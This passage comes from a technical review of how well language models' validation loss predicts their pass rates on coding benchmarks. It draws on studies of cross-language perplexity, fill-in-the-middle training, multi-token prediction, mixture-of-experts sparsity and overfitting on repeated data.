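The rank correlation between low irreducible loss and high pass@1 is only 0.2 in both columns. The same paper also reports losses from a separate experiment with models trained on a single language. These measured losses ran from about 0.35 for C# to 0.90 for Java, which had the second-lowest irreducible loss. The rank correlation between low measured loss and high pass@1 is 0.9 in the shuffled column and 0.6 in the paired one. With only five languages, changing the rank of one can turn a weak correlation into a strong one. The paper doesn't explain why Java's irreducible loss is so low when its measured loss is so high, and neither set of losses comes from the models that wrote the programs.

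Pairing the translations more than doubled the Java score but lowered the Python score by 8 points. The ranking of languages by pass rate therefore depends partly on how developers arrange the training data.

### Eighteen models, nearly the same ranking

Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured the perplexity of 18 models on 14 languages. They used 161 files per language from GitHub projects under copyleft licences, because some of the models' developers had excluded such code from at least part of their training data. Shell had the highest perplexity under every model. Java was always among the three lowest, with Go and C# usually close to it. Strongly typed languages mostly had lower perplexity than scripting languages, although C was an exception.

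Removing comments left the order of the languages nearly unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Each language's share of the training data for LLaMA, a model family from Meta, had no significant relation to perplexity. Kotti and colleagues suggest that code in a language with a small grammar can still be hard to predict if many different next lines are plausible. A Shell script, for example, may call almost any program next.

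The models' perplexities across languages were highly correlated, at 0.95 for a typical pair of models. When Kotti and colleagues repeated the measurement on the files from Xu and colleagues, the ranking of the nine shared languages had a correlation of 0.75 with the original ranking. The correlation between models of different sizes and generations suggests that the ranking mostly reflects the languages, and perhaps how tokenizers split their code, rather than any model's skill in them.

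Kotti and colleagues suggest that teams working in Shell, C, R or Perl might review generated code more strictly, although they didn't measure whether generated programs pass tests. The results from Cassano and colleagues give little support for using perplexity to decide how strictly to review code. Across the translated benchmarks, they found no overall effect of type annotations on Codex's pass rates, even though typed languages tend to have lower perplexity. The two studies used different models, so this is only an indirect test.

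### Loss and pass rate within one language

Comparing models on a single language avoids most of these problems, because verbosity and irreducible loss are then the same for every model. Xu and colleagues observed that models with lower perplexity on Python generally scored higher on HumanEval, and recommended perplexity as a useful measure that takes little compute. In their published figures for five models, the rank correlation between lower perplexity and higher pass@1 is 0.7. The main exception is CodeParrot, which was trained only on Python and has the third-lowest perplexity but the lowest pass@1.

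The models from Yang and colleagues also fit this pattern. In all five languages, pass@1 rose with each increase in model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for instance from 10% to 37% in C#. Their scaling laws imply that the loss also fell, although model size could explain both trends. During the training run by Xing and colleagues, the loss on reference solutions tracked scores in Python, Java, C++ and SQL, though least closely in SQL.

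Loss is also a weak predictor of SQL performance across released models. Xuyang and colleagues measured bits per character (BPC) separately on Python and SQL and compared each with benchmarks in the same language, finding a good fit for Python but a poor one for SQL. They attribute this mainly to pretraining data centred on Python, which leaves models with inconsistent SQL skills. That explains why SQL scores vary, but not why loss doesn't track them, since a model that has seen little SQL should also have a high loss on it.

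Another possible cause is that the validation text doesn't match the task. The SQL benchmarks, BIRD and Spider, test whether a model can write a query that answers a question about a database. Many SQL files on GitHub instead create tables or load data, so a model could predict them well without being good at turning questions into queries. The SQL sample was also small, at about 700,000 characters compared with 7 million for Python.

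### Stray text and uneven skills in McEval

McEval, a benchmark for writing code in many languages, fitted so badly that Xuyang and colleagues advise against using it on its own. Some models with very low scores kept writing after their answer, adding repetitions, meaningless characters or text in several human languages. The problem was worst in the Qwen models and pushed their scores into single digits. Loss on ordinary files can't reflect this, because it is measured only on the tokens in the file, not on what a model would write after them. A reference-solution loss could reflect part of the problem if it included the marker that ends the answer.

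Unusually high McEval scores came mostly from C and C++. OpenCoder-1.5B, for example, scored well above OpenCoder-8B only because of its results in these two languages, while both models' Python results were normal. C and C++ made up only about 9% of the validation text, against 41% for Python, so they have little weight in the combined BPC.

### Writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code

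Xuyang and colleagues also fitted separate curves for four kinds of task. The curve for writing code fitted fairly well. Results for repairing code had particularly high variance, which they attribute to a benchmark with few and difficult test cases. The curves for explaining code and for reasoning about it, which includes predicting what a program does without running it, also fitted less well than the curve for the combined score. They conclude that an evaluation needs several tasks, because models perform unevenly across them.

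Validation loss can predict the average of several task scores well even if it predicts none of them especially well individually. Suppose the loss has a correlation of 0.8 with each of four scores, and the parts it doesn't predict are independent and equally large. Averaging the scores mostly cancels out those parts and raises the correlation to 0.94. The high correlation that Xuyang and colleagues found for their combined score is therefore compatible with much weaker correlations for each task. A developer who wants a model for repairing code can't assume that loss predicts repair performance as well as it predicts the combined score.

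The form of the text may matter too. In a repair problem, the model receives a faulty program and must produce a corrected one, and in a reasoning problem it may have to give a function's output. Ordinary repository files rarely have either form, so a model's average loss on them reflects the knowledge these tasks require but hardly measures its ability to do them.

### How one training sample affects different tasks

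Xing and colleagues measured how much the losses on different tasks have in common. They took the final checkpoint of their model and trained it for a single step on one sample of new data. The sample's influence on a task is

I(x) = L(D | M) − L(D | M′)

where D is the set of reference solutions for the task, M the model before the step and M′ the model after training on sample x. A positive value means that the sample lowered the loss. They repeated this, starting from the same checkpoint, for 20,000 samples, with 2,000 from each of ten languages. If two tasks benefit from the same samples, their influence scores have a high rank correlation.

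The correlations among the Python, Java and C++ versions of HumanEval were all above 0.5. HumanEval's correlations with the SQL benchmark were lower but still above 0.2. MBPP, DS-1000 and CrossCodeEval had no notable correlation with each other or with HumanEval in Python, even though all four use Python. DS-1000 correlated negatively with the three HumanEval versions, at −0.11, −0.26 and −0.38. With 20,000 samples, chance can't plausibly explain −0.38, so samples that helped with one kind of problem tended to hurt performance on the other.

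Xing and colleagues conclude that similar content matters more than a shared language. However, CodeLlama-34B wrote the HumanEval solutions in all three languages, whereas the other benchmarks came with their own solutions, so the high correlations within HumanEval may partly reflect one model's way of writing code. This would help explain why HumanEval in Python and MBPP are so weakly correlated, even though both ask for short Python functions. Repeating the analysis with solutions from several authors for each problem would separate the two explanations.

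Training samples in the task's own language helped least on average for HumanEval in Python, HumanEval in C++ and the SQL benchmark. Their influence scores had the lowest mean of all ten languages and the widest spread. On HumanEval in Python, Python samples had a mean influence of −0.00028 with a standard deviation of 0.00104, compared with −0.00002 and 0.00068 for JavaScript. If the scores are roughly normal, about 39% of the Python samples lowered the loss, against 49% of the JavaScript samples. But the Python samples included more that lowered the loss a lot and more that raised it a lot.

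A single step on a single file differs from ordinary training, where each step averages over many files. To check that influence scores matter for actual performance, Xing and colleagues continued training on either the 10,000 samples with the highest scores or the 10,000 with the lowest. Over five repetitions, the high-scoring samples generally led to better results on most tasks. However, the scores depend on the stage of training. Scores at the 20 and 100 billion token checkpoints had a rank correlation of only 0.26, so the relations between tasks may also differ earlier in training.

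These results can be compatible with the twenty-checkpoint comparison, in which lower losses on all seven tasks went with better scores, because more training on a single mixture of data can lower every loss at once. When a developer chooses between two datasets, that shared benefit largely cancels out, and the differences between samples decide the result. A loss on one task that tracks the pass rate on another during a run may therefore lead the developer to choose the wrong dataset for the second task.

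### What the validation text has to match

A validation set for judging a coding skill therefore has to match the language, the kind of problem and the form of the answer. If it matched only the language, the same set would be used for HumanEval in Python and DS-1000, despite their different kinds of problem. A set that matched only the problems would leave out syntax and libraries, and would hide uneven skills like those of the OpenCoder models in C and C++.

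Developers also need to report the losses separately. In the validation set used by Xuyang and colleagues, SQL makes up about 4% of the characters. If a model's BPC on SQL rose by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44, the combined BPC would rise by only 0.0016, which is less than the variation of about 0.002 that Huang and colleagues found when they measured the same model on different samples of web text.

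To compare languages, an evaluator would need the same programs in each, with the loss summed over the whole program. Yang and colleagues built a similar dataset by having annotators rewrite 50 Python files by hand in six other languages. They used the files to measure translation, so the model saw the program in one language before predicting it in another. Giving the model a plain description instead would make the test closer to ordinary code generation, though the loss would still reflect harmless choices of names and style.

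Reference solutions from the target benchmark are the closest match, but Xing and colleagues warn that if developers also use them to select training data, the model may become too specialised or pick up patterns from the benchmark. They recommend a general validation set that balances the needs of specific tasks with broader reasoning, but leave open how to build one.

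## Experiments that change the training objective or the architecture

Researchers can test whether loss is a good guide to a single design decision by training several models on the same text and changing only what the models predict or one feature of their architecture. They can then check whether the model with the lower loss also writes more programs that pass their tests. This isolates the decision better than comparing released models, which differ in many ways, or checkpoints from one run, which differ mainly in how long they have trained.

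### Teaching a model to fill a gap

An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so it can't use the code that comes after the cursor. This is a handicap in an editor, where a programmer may delete three lines from a function and want new ones that fit the code on both sides. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, taught models to do this by reordering their training text. They cut a document at two random characters and moved the middle piece to the end:

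prefix, middle, suffix → prefix, suffix, middle

The model still predicts one token at a time, but it already has the suffix in its context when it reaches the middle. Special markers separate the pieces, and the model has to learn to end the middle with an end-of-text marker at the point where its text joins the suffix. In half of the reordered documents, the suffix came first, followed by the prefix and the middle.

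The fill-in-the-middle rate is the share of documents reordered in this way. Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from the Python corpus used for Codex. They trained each size once at a rate of zero and once at 50%.

Bavarian and colleagues tested infilling by removing part of a HumanEval reference solution, having the model write the missing part, and running the problem's unit tests. Two benchmarks from earlier work remove one line (1,033 tasks) or several (5,815 tasks). Bavarian and colleagues added a third that removes the text between two random positions (1,640 tasks), so a gap can begin or end in the middle of a word.

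Learning to infill did not make the models worse at ordinary code generation. At every size, the models trained with and without infilling had nearly the same left-to-right loss on held-out code, and their HumanEval pass rates differed by no more than the margin of error. Bavarian and colleagues then trained six models with 844 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, at infilling rates from zero to 100%. Neither the left-to-right loss nor the HumanEval score changed noticeably at rates up to 90%.

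A developer who looked only at the left-to-right loss would therefore have correctly concluded that the reordering did no harm. This is limited evidence that the loss predicts coding performance, because when both measures stay level, the comparison can't show whether a real difference in one would appear in the other. The only clear difference came at a reordering rate of 100%, where the left-to-right loss got worse but HumanEval scores stayed about the same.

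### A difference in loss that looked negligible

Bavarian and colleagues also measured the loss on held-out code reordered in the same way. This infilling loss clearly separated models with some fill-in-the-middle training from models with none. Among models with some, the loss barely depended on the fill-in-the-middle rate, but infilling pass rates rose steadily until the fill-in-the-middle rate reached about 90%. This pattern held across model sizes.

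| Parameters | Fill-in-the-middle rate | Single line | Several lines | Random span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 844M | 50% | 59.5% | 29.3% | 37.9% |
| 844M | 90% | 62.2% | 30.5% | 42.0% |
| 6.9B | 50% | 73.0% | 40.6% | 52.1% |
| 6.9B | 90% | 75.1% | 44.1% | 55.1% |

These pass rates come from prompts that put the suffix first. With the prefix first, the smaller model gained 2.5 to 6.6 points from the higher rate. Each row is a single training run, but the higher rate did better in every comparison. The gains are moderate, and Bavarian and colleagues consider 50% close to the best setting.

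The researchers had chosen a rate of 50% because early comparisons, which measured only loss, suggested that 90% would bring almost no benefit. By the time the pass rates showed otherwise, they had already trained the main series. Repeating it would have cost too much, so they trained one more 6.9-billion-parameter model at 90%.

A second experiment changed when the reordering happens. Training software joins documents and cuts the result into pieces of a fixed length, here 2,048 tokens. If it reorders the documents before cutting, a long document's suffix can end up in a different piece from its middle, and the model can't learn to connect them. Reordering after the cut improved the infilling loss by only 0.001 nats per token but clearly raised pass rates across the range of model sizes. Bavarian and colleagues think both experiments show the same effect, because cutting documents after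 reordering leaves fewer intact examples, as a lower rate does.

In both experiments the infilling loss fell when performance improved, so a developer who took the model with the lowest loss would have chosen well. It was a mistake to treat such a small difference as a tie, because 0.001 nats per token adds up to one nat over a document of 1,000 tokens. If all of that came from the end-of-text marker, the marker's probability would be 2.7 times as high, for instance 82% instead of 30%.

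Missing that marker is a common failure in infilling. The model keeps writing, never connects to the suffix, and leaves a program that may not parse. Bavarian and colleagues did not break the loss down by token, so the calculation shows only that a negligible average can hide a large effect.

They also trained three models with 411 million parameters that differed in where the cuts could fall, and the results show how much can depend on the few tokens at the edges of a gap. The model trained with cuts only between lines passed 58.6% of the single-line tasks but 1.5% of the random-span tasks. With cuts at any character, the figures were 55.7% and 32.1%. With cuts only between tokens, they were 54.8% and 10.2%. The random-span figure was lower than with character cuts because the model had not been trained to complete a token split by a cut.

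### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the objective more directly. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next n tokens from each position. A shared network processes the text, and n output layers, called heads, each predict a token at a different distance. The training loss is the sum of the heads' losses. The trained model can generate code with the next-token head alone.

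Each extra head adds a layer, so Gloeckle and colleagues removed the same number of layers from the shared network to keep the parameter count equal. They trained models of six sizes on code, the four smaller ones on 91 billion tokens and the two largest on about 210 billion. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

| Parameters | MBPP, next token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, next token | HumanEval, four tokens |
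|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6B | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3B | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3B | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7B | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13B | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Multi-token prediction hurt the smallest models and helped the largest. In a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 22.8% with one predicted token to 24.0% with four, then fell to 20.0% with eight. The advantage shrank with longer training. After four passes over the data, or one trillion tokens in total, four-token prediction was still 2.4 points ahead of one-token prediction on MBPP but level with it on HumanEval.

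Gloeckle and colleagues don't report the next-token loss of these code models, so we can't tell which model a developer would have chosen by loss. They speculate that pass rates might improve without a lower next-token loss because of the few decisive tokens in a text, which they call choice points.

The prediction of a head that looks three tokens ahead depends on any choice that falls in between, so a mistaken choice adds to the loss of several heads at several positions. When a model predicts n tokens at once, a choice point affects n(n+1)/2 terms of the training loss by Gloeckle and colleagues' count, compared with n for an inconsequential token. With four predicted tokens, that is 10 terms against 4, so choice points get 2.5 times the weight. Ordinary validation loss gives every token the same weight, so this change of emphasis wouldn't show up as an improvement unless the average also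 fell.

### The missing loss figures, two years later

Multi-token prediction has since become common. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. One reason is that the extra heads can speed up generation by drafting tokens for the model to check in parallel. Its future in pretraining is less certain, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced it with a drafting model trained after pretraining.

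Teoh ran the comparison that was missing in 2024, although not on code. Teoh trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 31.5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. One model predicted only the next token, and another had three extra heads. A third used Soft-MTP, Teoh's proposed variant, in which the extra heads learn mainly from the model's own next-token predictions. Those predictions come from later positions, where the model has more of the text as context, and they are less noisy targets than the single token that happened to follow.

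After pretraining, Teoh removed the extra heads and trained each model on 21 billion tokens of Python with the ordinary next-token loss.

| Pretraining objective | Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | HumanEval pass@16 | HumanEval pass@64 | MBPP pass@16 | MBPP pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 10.57 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 58.8% |
| Multi-token | 10.89 | 31.7% | 40.9% | 48.3% | 59.8% |
| Soft-MTP | 10.74 | 32.0% | 43.9% | 47.9% | 61.0% |

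The next-token model had the lowest loss on held-out text from the pretraining corpus, but also the lowest pass rate in every column. Of the two multi-token models, the one with lower loss mostly had higher pass rates. Teoh also tested a version that trains the heads, and the output layer they share, directly to match the model's own predictions. It had the same perplexity as Soft-MTP, 10.74, but lower pass rates on both benchmarks at every number of samples.

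Some of these gaps are small. At pass@64, the three models in the table solved 64, 67 and 72 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so standard multi-token prediction led next-token training by three problems. The extra heads also required 26% more computation per training token. With equal computation, the next-token model could have trained on more text, which would have lowered its loss further and might have raised its pass rates.

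The choice of validation text matters here too. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, Soft-MTP had a perplexity of 17.49 and the next-token model 17.50. Standard multi-token prediction was worst at 18.16, although it beat the next-token model on code. Loss on Python after the second stage of training would be a fairer test of whether loss predicts coding ability, since all three models had the same objective by then.

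Teoh's measurements suggest why multi-token training raises the next-token loss. About 80% of the training signal that the extra heads send into the shared network comes from a noisy component that, on average, raises this loss. The increase in loss shrank with model size, from 0.048 nats per token at 167 million parameters to 0.030 at 1.2 billion. In Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments, the effect of multi-token training on pass rates was also more favourable in larger models, but the two set-ups are too different to establish a link.

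### More experts and a lower loss

A mixture-of-experts model replaces one part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router picks a few of them to do the work. With E experts and k active ones, the sparsity is

sparsity = 1 − k / E

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model increases its total parameters but hardly changes the computation per token, which depends on k, the number of experts that process each token. Many of the largest current models use this design.

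Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, varied the number of experts from 8 to 256 and the number of active experts from 2 to 16, at several layer widths. For the coding experiments, they trained on 125 billion tokens, of which 95 billion were educational Python code, repeated four times, and the rest were web text.

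Adding experts improved both the loss and the pass rates when few parameters were active per token. With many active parameters, the training loss kept improving as the number of experts grew, but pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP peaked and then fell, so the model with the lowest training loss did not have the highest pass@1.

Nakamura and colleagues also measured the reference-solution loss. On both benchmarks, it fell with the training loss up to a point and then rose, which matches the decline in pass rates. A developer who tracked this loss would have had a warning of the decline without running any programs.

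The result for held-out corpus loss is less clear. It generally fell as models grew, but Nakamura and colleagues note that for the largest models it "does not fully converge". Some of the improvement in training loss may have come from memorising the repeated Python. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, which makes this explanation more likely.

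Memorisation of repeated text can't explain the parallel results in mathematics, because Nakamura and colleagues trained those models on a different mixture that used only part of each source. As they added experts, training and validation loss both fell, but accuracy on the GSM8K math problems peaked and then dropped. The peak came at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions kept rising as the loss fell.

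One likely reason is that each expert trains on fewer tokens as the number of experts grows. If tokens are split evenly, each expert processes about 31 billion, a quarter of the total, when two of eight experts are active, but only about one billion when two of 256 are active. Extra experts can still store more facts, which lowers the average loss, but each has fewer examples to learn general procedures from.

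The amount of computation per token seems to matter as well. Among models with equal training loss, those with more active experts solved more math problems. Lower learning rates and smaller initial weights also gave better math scores at the same training loss, so average loss did not fully predict reasoning performance even when the number of experts stayed the same.

### Improvements on unequal tokens

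Changes to the training objective or architecture probably affect how well a model predicts some tokens more than others. Fill-in-the-middle training should help most at the boundaries between new and existing code. Multi-token prediction gives more weight to choice points, the tokens that most affect what follows. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model seems to help more with facts than with reasoning. Validation loss doesn't show these differences because it is averaged over the whole corpus.

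As in the earlier example of models C and D, the model with the higher average loss can then pass more often. The gap between standard multi-token and next-token training in Teoh's experiment, about 0.03 nats per token, is compatible with this. On a 100-token solution, an objective that raised the loss by 0.04 nats on each of 95 harmless tokens and lowered it by 0.16 nats on each of five decisive ones would produce the same gap and more than double the chance of getting all five decisive tokens right.

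None of these studies measured loss separately on decisive and harmless tokens, so the explanation remains an inference. Researchers could test it by marking the reference-solution tokens whose replacement makes the tests fail, then comparing the models' losses on only those tokens. Loss on whole reference solutions did reveal the problem with too many experts, but using validation text that resembles the task isn't always enough to reveal a difference in performance. Bavarian and colleagues measured infilling loss on code in exactly the format their models had to complete, and the average loss still made a useful change look negligible.

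## Experiments that repeat the training data

Changing the objective or architecture had only a small effect on the loss in most of these experiments. Training on the same text many times can make validation loss rise steeply, but in several experiments task scores kept improving long after the loss began to rise.

### Why developers repeat code

Some programming languages have far less public code than others. After filtering, the training corpus for *StarCoder* (2023), an open code model, had 60 gigabytes of Python but 9 of Rust, 7 of Ruby, 1 of OCaml and 0.3 of R. At about three bytes per token, that is 20 billion tokens of Python and 100 million of R. *Agnostics* (2025) focuses on languages that each account for at most 0.5% of public code.

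Newer collections are larger, but developers discard much of what they collect. For OpenCoder, Huang, Cheng and colleagues kept 271 of 493 gigabytes of deduplicated Python. Stricter selection leaves much less. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a high-quality set of about 130 billion tokens from all its sources, and the high-quality Python set that *UltraData-Code* (2026) uses as a baseline has about 50 billion tokens.

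Pretraining runs can use trillions of tokens, so developers often train on their best code more than once. One pass over the data is called an epoch. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a pretraining phase with three epochs of curated repository code and two of synthetic code derived from it. This much repetition does little harm, since Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for about four epochs for models trained to predict the next token.

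### What overfitting looks like

With more repetition, training loss keeps falling because the model memorises its data. Validation loss falls to a minimum and then rises, which is the usual sign of overfitting. On English web text, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) places the minimum at roughly 9 to 14 epochs, and earlier for larger models. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the minimum came at epoch 16 of 100, and the loss rose steadily afterwards.

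The rise can be very large when the dataset is small. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports on models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Their validation loss reached its minimum within about five epochs, and by epoch 32 it was 2.7 to 2.8 nats higher. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities they assigned to the correct next token had fallen to about a fifteenth of its best value.

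A developer who relied on validation loss alone would stop training when it reached its minimum. This is the right choice only if the model's programs also stop improving at that point.

### The same Python for 150 epochs

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens of Python for about 150 epochs, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. They drew the tokens at random from RefineCode, the corpus used to train OpenCoder. More Python code than that exists, but they consider 10 billion tokens a realistic amount of good data for some programming languages.

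One model was autoregressive, like the others so far, and predicted each token from the ones before it. The other was a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore randomly hidden tokens using the visible text on both sides. To write a program, it starts with every position hidden and fills in one or more at a time, in any order.

Ni and colleagues tested both models on MBPP, HumanEval and stricter versions of each, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which run more tests on every program. The autoregressive model's validation loss started rising early, but its benchmark scores didn't start falling until later. A developer who stopped training at the lowest loss would therefore have missed the model's best pass rates. The paper plots the pass rates as curves and doesn't state how many epochs passed between the rise in loss and the fall in scores.

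It is unclear which text this loss was measured on. In its general description of the experiments, the paper names one validation set, taken from C4, a collection of English web pages, and it names no other for the Python run. If the team used C4 there too, the curve shows how well a model trained on Python predicts English prose. The model could get worse at that without getting worse at Python, so the result is weak evidence about loss on held-out code.

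The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one early in training on MBPP and MBPP+. On HumanEval and HumanEval+, the two models' scores met only near the end, while the learning rate was decaying. Ni and colleagues suspect that prompting caused the difference, because they included three solved examples in the MBPP prompts (three-shot) and none in the HumanEval prompts (zero-shot). Running MBPP without examples would test this explanation. The benchmarks' different problems may also have contributed, as may a change of data, since the team had set aside a billion of the 10 billion tokens for the decay phase.

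Both benchmarks were run on the same checkpoints. Between the two crossovers, the diffusion model was ahead on MBPP and the autoregressive model was ahead on HumanEval, so no ranking of the two models by a single loss could have been right for both.

### Rising loss on right and wrong answers

To explain how scores can improve while loss rises, Ni and colleagues trained another autoregressive model, with one billion parameters, on 1.5 billion tokens for 64 epochs and measured its loss on the answer options of multiple-choice tests. At the first measurement, a little over one epoch into training, the loss was already much lower on the right options than on the wrong ones. Once the model began to overfit, loss rose on both, but faster on the wrong options, so the gap kept widening. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on the options' relative likelihoods, so it could keep improving.

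Ni and colleagues measured this gap only on multiple-choice tasks, but they hypothesize that it extends to code generation. They reason that a model writing a program chooses one token at a time, so overconfidence about inessential tokens should do little damage.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the multiple-choice result supports it only indirectly, because pass rates for sampled programs depend on absolute probabilities, not relative ones. If the loss on one correct program rises, the pass rate falls unless other correct programs become more likely.

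### How overconfidence inflates the average

A few very bad predictions can dominate an average loss. For example, a model that overfits may get slightly better at predicting 98 tokens of a 100-token solution but assign nearly all its probability to the wrong token in the other two positions, which can raise its average loss.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 98 tokens | 0.98 | 0.99 |
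| Probability of each of the other two | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Average loss in nats per token | 0.052 | 0.148 |
| Chance of getting all 98 tokens right | 14% | 37% |

The average loss nearly triples, and two tokens account for 93% of the new total. If those tokens are variable names and the model's own choices work just as well, the pass rate rises from 14% to 37%. If they determine whether the program works, the chance of writing the solution correctly drops from 0.6% to practically zero. The average loss is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to distinguish between them.

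Under greedy decoding, overconfidence can raise the loss without changing the code a model writes. Sharpening all of the model's probabilities leaves the most probable token at each step unchanged, but it increases the loss wherever the reference has a different token. A developer could check for this by flattening the probabilities with a temperature above 1 and measuring the loss again. If most of the rise disappears, much of it came from overconfidence.

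Ni and colleagues also trained billion-parameter models for 96 epochs on a billion tokens of low-, medium- or high-quality web text. Benchmark scores improved with data quality, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. They attribute this mismatch to overconfidence too. Another possible reason is that the medium-quality text was the most similar to the C4 validation set.

### Why diffusion and autoregressive losses aren't comparable

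An autoregressive model's loss gives the exact probability of a text, because the model always writes from left to right. A masked diffusion model can reach the same text by filling in its tokens in many different orders. If it chooses the order at random, the probability of the text is the average of its probabilities over all possible orders. A long text has far too many orders to add up, so developers average the logarithms over a random sample of orders instead. For a text y,

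−ln E[p(y | order)] ≤ E[−ln p(y | order)]

where E is the average over orders. The left side is the true summed loss, and the right side is what developers usually report. Suppose a text has only two possible orders, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. Its true loss is −ln 0.0505, or 3.0 nats, but the reported loss is 4.6 nats. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the loss, and the distance between the two is usually unknown.

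The bound also assumes that the model fills in positions in random order. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) points out that large open diffusion models instead use fixed rules, such as filling in the position where the model is most confident. A fixed rule gives each text only one possible order, so *DUEL* can compute the text's exact probability by following the rule, inserting the true token at each step and adding up the log-probabilities.

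On held-out web text, the autoregressive model had a perplexity of 17.54. A comparable masked diffusion model had an upper bound of 22.98 and an exact perplexity of 21.86, so using the bound accounted for about a fifth of the apparent gap. In the scaling comparison, a diffusion model needed about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss when its loss was estimated with the bound, and about 9 times when it was calculated exactly.

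A comparison can still show that a diffusion model has the lower loss. With 100 million tokens of English web text, Prabhudesai and colleagues reached a best validation loss of 3.71 with autoregressive models and 3.55 with diffusion models. Because 3.55 is an upper bound, the diffusion model's true loss under random ordering must also be below 3.71. A bound above 3.71 would not have shown which model was better.

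A model with lower loss on text doesn't necessarily solve more problems. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found that perplexity is informative within one type of diffusion model but can mislead when used to compare types. At 1.7 billion parameters, a model trained to correct randomly replaced tokens had worse perplexity than the masked diffusion and autoregressive models, but after fine-tuning it solved more of the GSM8K math problems than either.

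A diffusion model's loss can still be compared with its own earlier values, and it also rises eventually. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports this rise for every combination of model size and dataset across 24,000 runs. As with autoregressive models, larger models overfit sooner, and more unique data delays overfitting.

### When task scores fall too

In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), Gao, Luo and colleagues trained an autoregressive model with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens of mixed text for 120 epochs. Validation loss began to rise at about epoch 28, but accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks didn't begin to fall until about epoch 84. The validation text came from the same corpus as the training data, so a mismatch between the two can't explain the delay.

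They also tried to prevent overfitting with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Switching off 10% of the attention weights stopped the loss from rising but did not significantly improve the benchmark scores. Applying the same rate of dropout to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 51.3%.

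Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, found much more serious damage. They trained models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, varying how much of that was repetition. An autoregressive model that saw every token once averaged 26.1 on nine multiple-choice tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the training data was 250 million tokens repeated 128 times, the held-out loss climbed and the average score was 9.4.

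Part of that drop came from having less text. But a model trained on the same 250 million tokens with a combination of autoregressive and diffusion objectives scored 19.1. More than half of the 16.7-point drop was avoidable, so the rising loss did accompany real harm in this case. Autoregressive models overfitted at roughly 32 or more repetitions but not at 16 or fewer.

Prabhudesai and colleagues report that loss and task scores mostly agree. For each of two dataset sizes, they took the autoregressive model and the diffusion model with the lowest validation loss and compared them on nine language tasks. The diffusion models did better in 15 of the 18 comparisons. But this method leaves out any improvement in a model's scores after its loss reaches its lowest point. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this could have put the autoregressive models at a disadvantage.

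In two fine-tuning experiments, scores for generated text continued to improve after validation loss began to rise. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes five epochs of fine-tuning in which validation loss was lowest after the first. Two measures of word overlap with reference answers peaked at the second and third epochs, then dropped sharply. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained repeatedly on worked reasoning examples. Its validation loss rose substantially, but its accuracy on reasoning benchmarks improved with every increase in the number of epochs. These models had already been pretrained on far more text, so the results may not apply to pretraining from scratch on a small code corpus.

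A rising loss is therefore a warning that scores may fall later, but it doesn't show that they have fallen. The delay was one or two epochs in *PLLuM* and about 56 in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, so a developer can't rely on a fixed number of extra epochs. The warning is more serious when the loss keeps climbing after dozens of repetitions, as it did for Samuel and Charpentier, or when it also rises on reference solutions, as it did in Nakamura and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models.

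The experiments on repeated code lack a comparison of pass rates with loss on clearly identified code. Researchers could make this comparison by computing the loss of the autoregressive checkpoints from the 150-epoch run on held-out Python and on reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval. If the loss on held-out Python also began to rise well before the pass rates fell, the experiment would be much stronger evidence against stopping training at the minimum validation loss.

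## Using loss in small runs to choose data and forecast larger models

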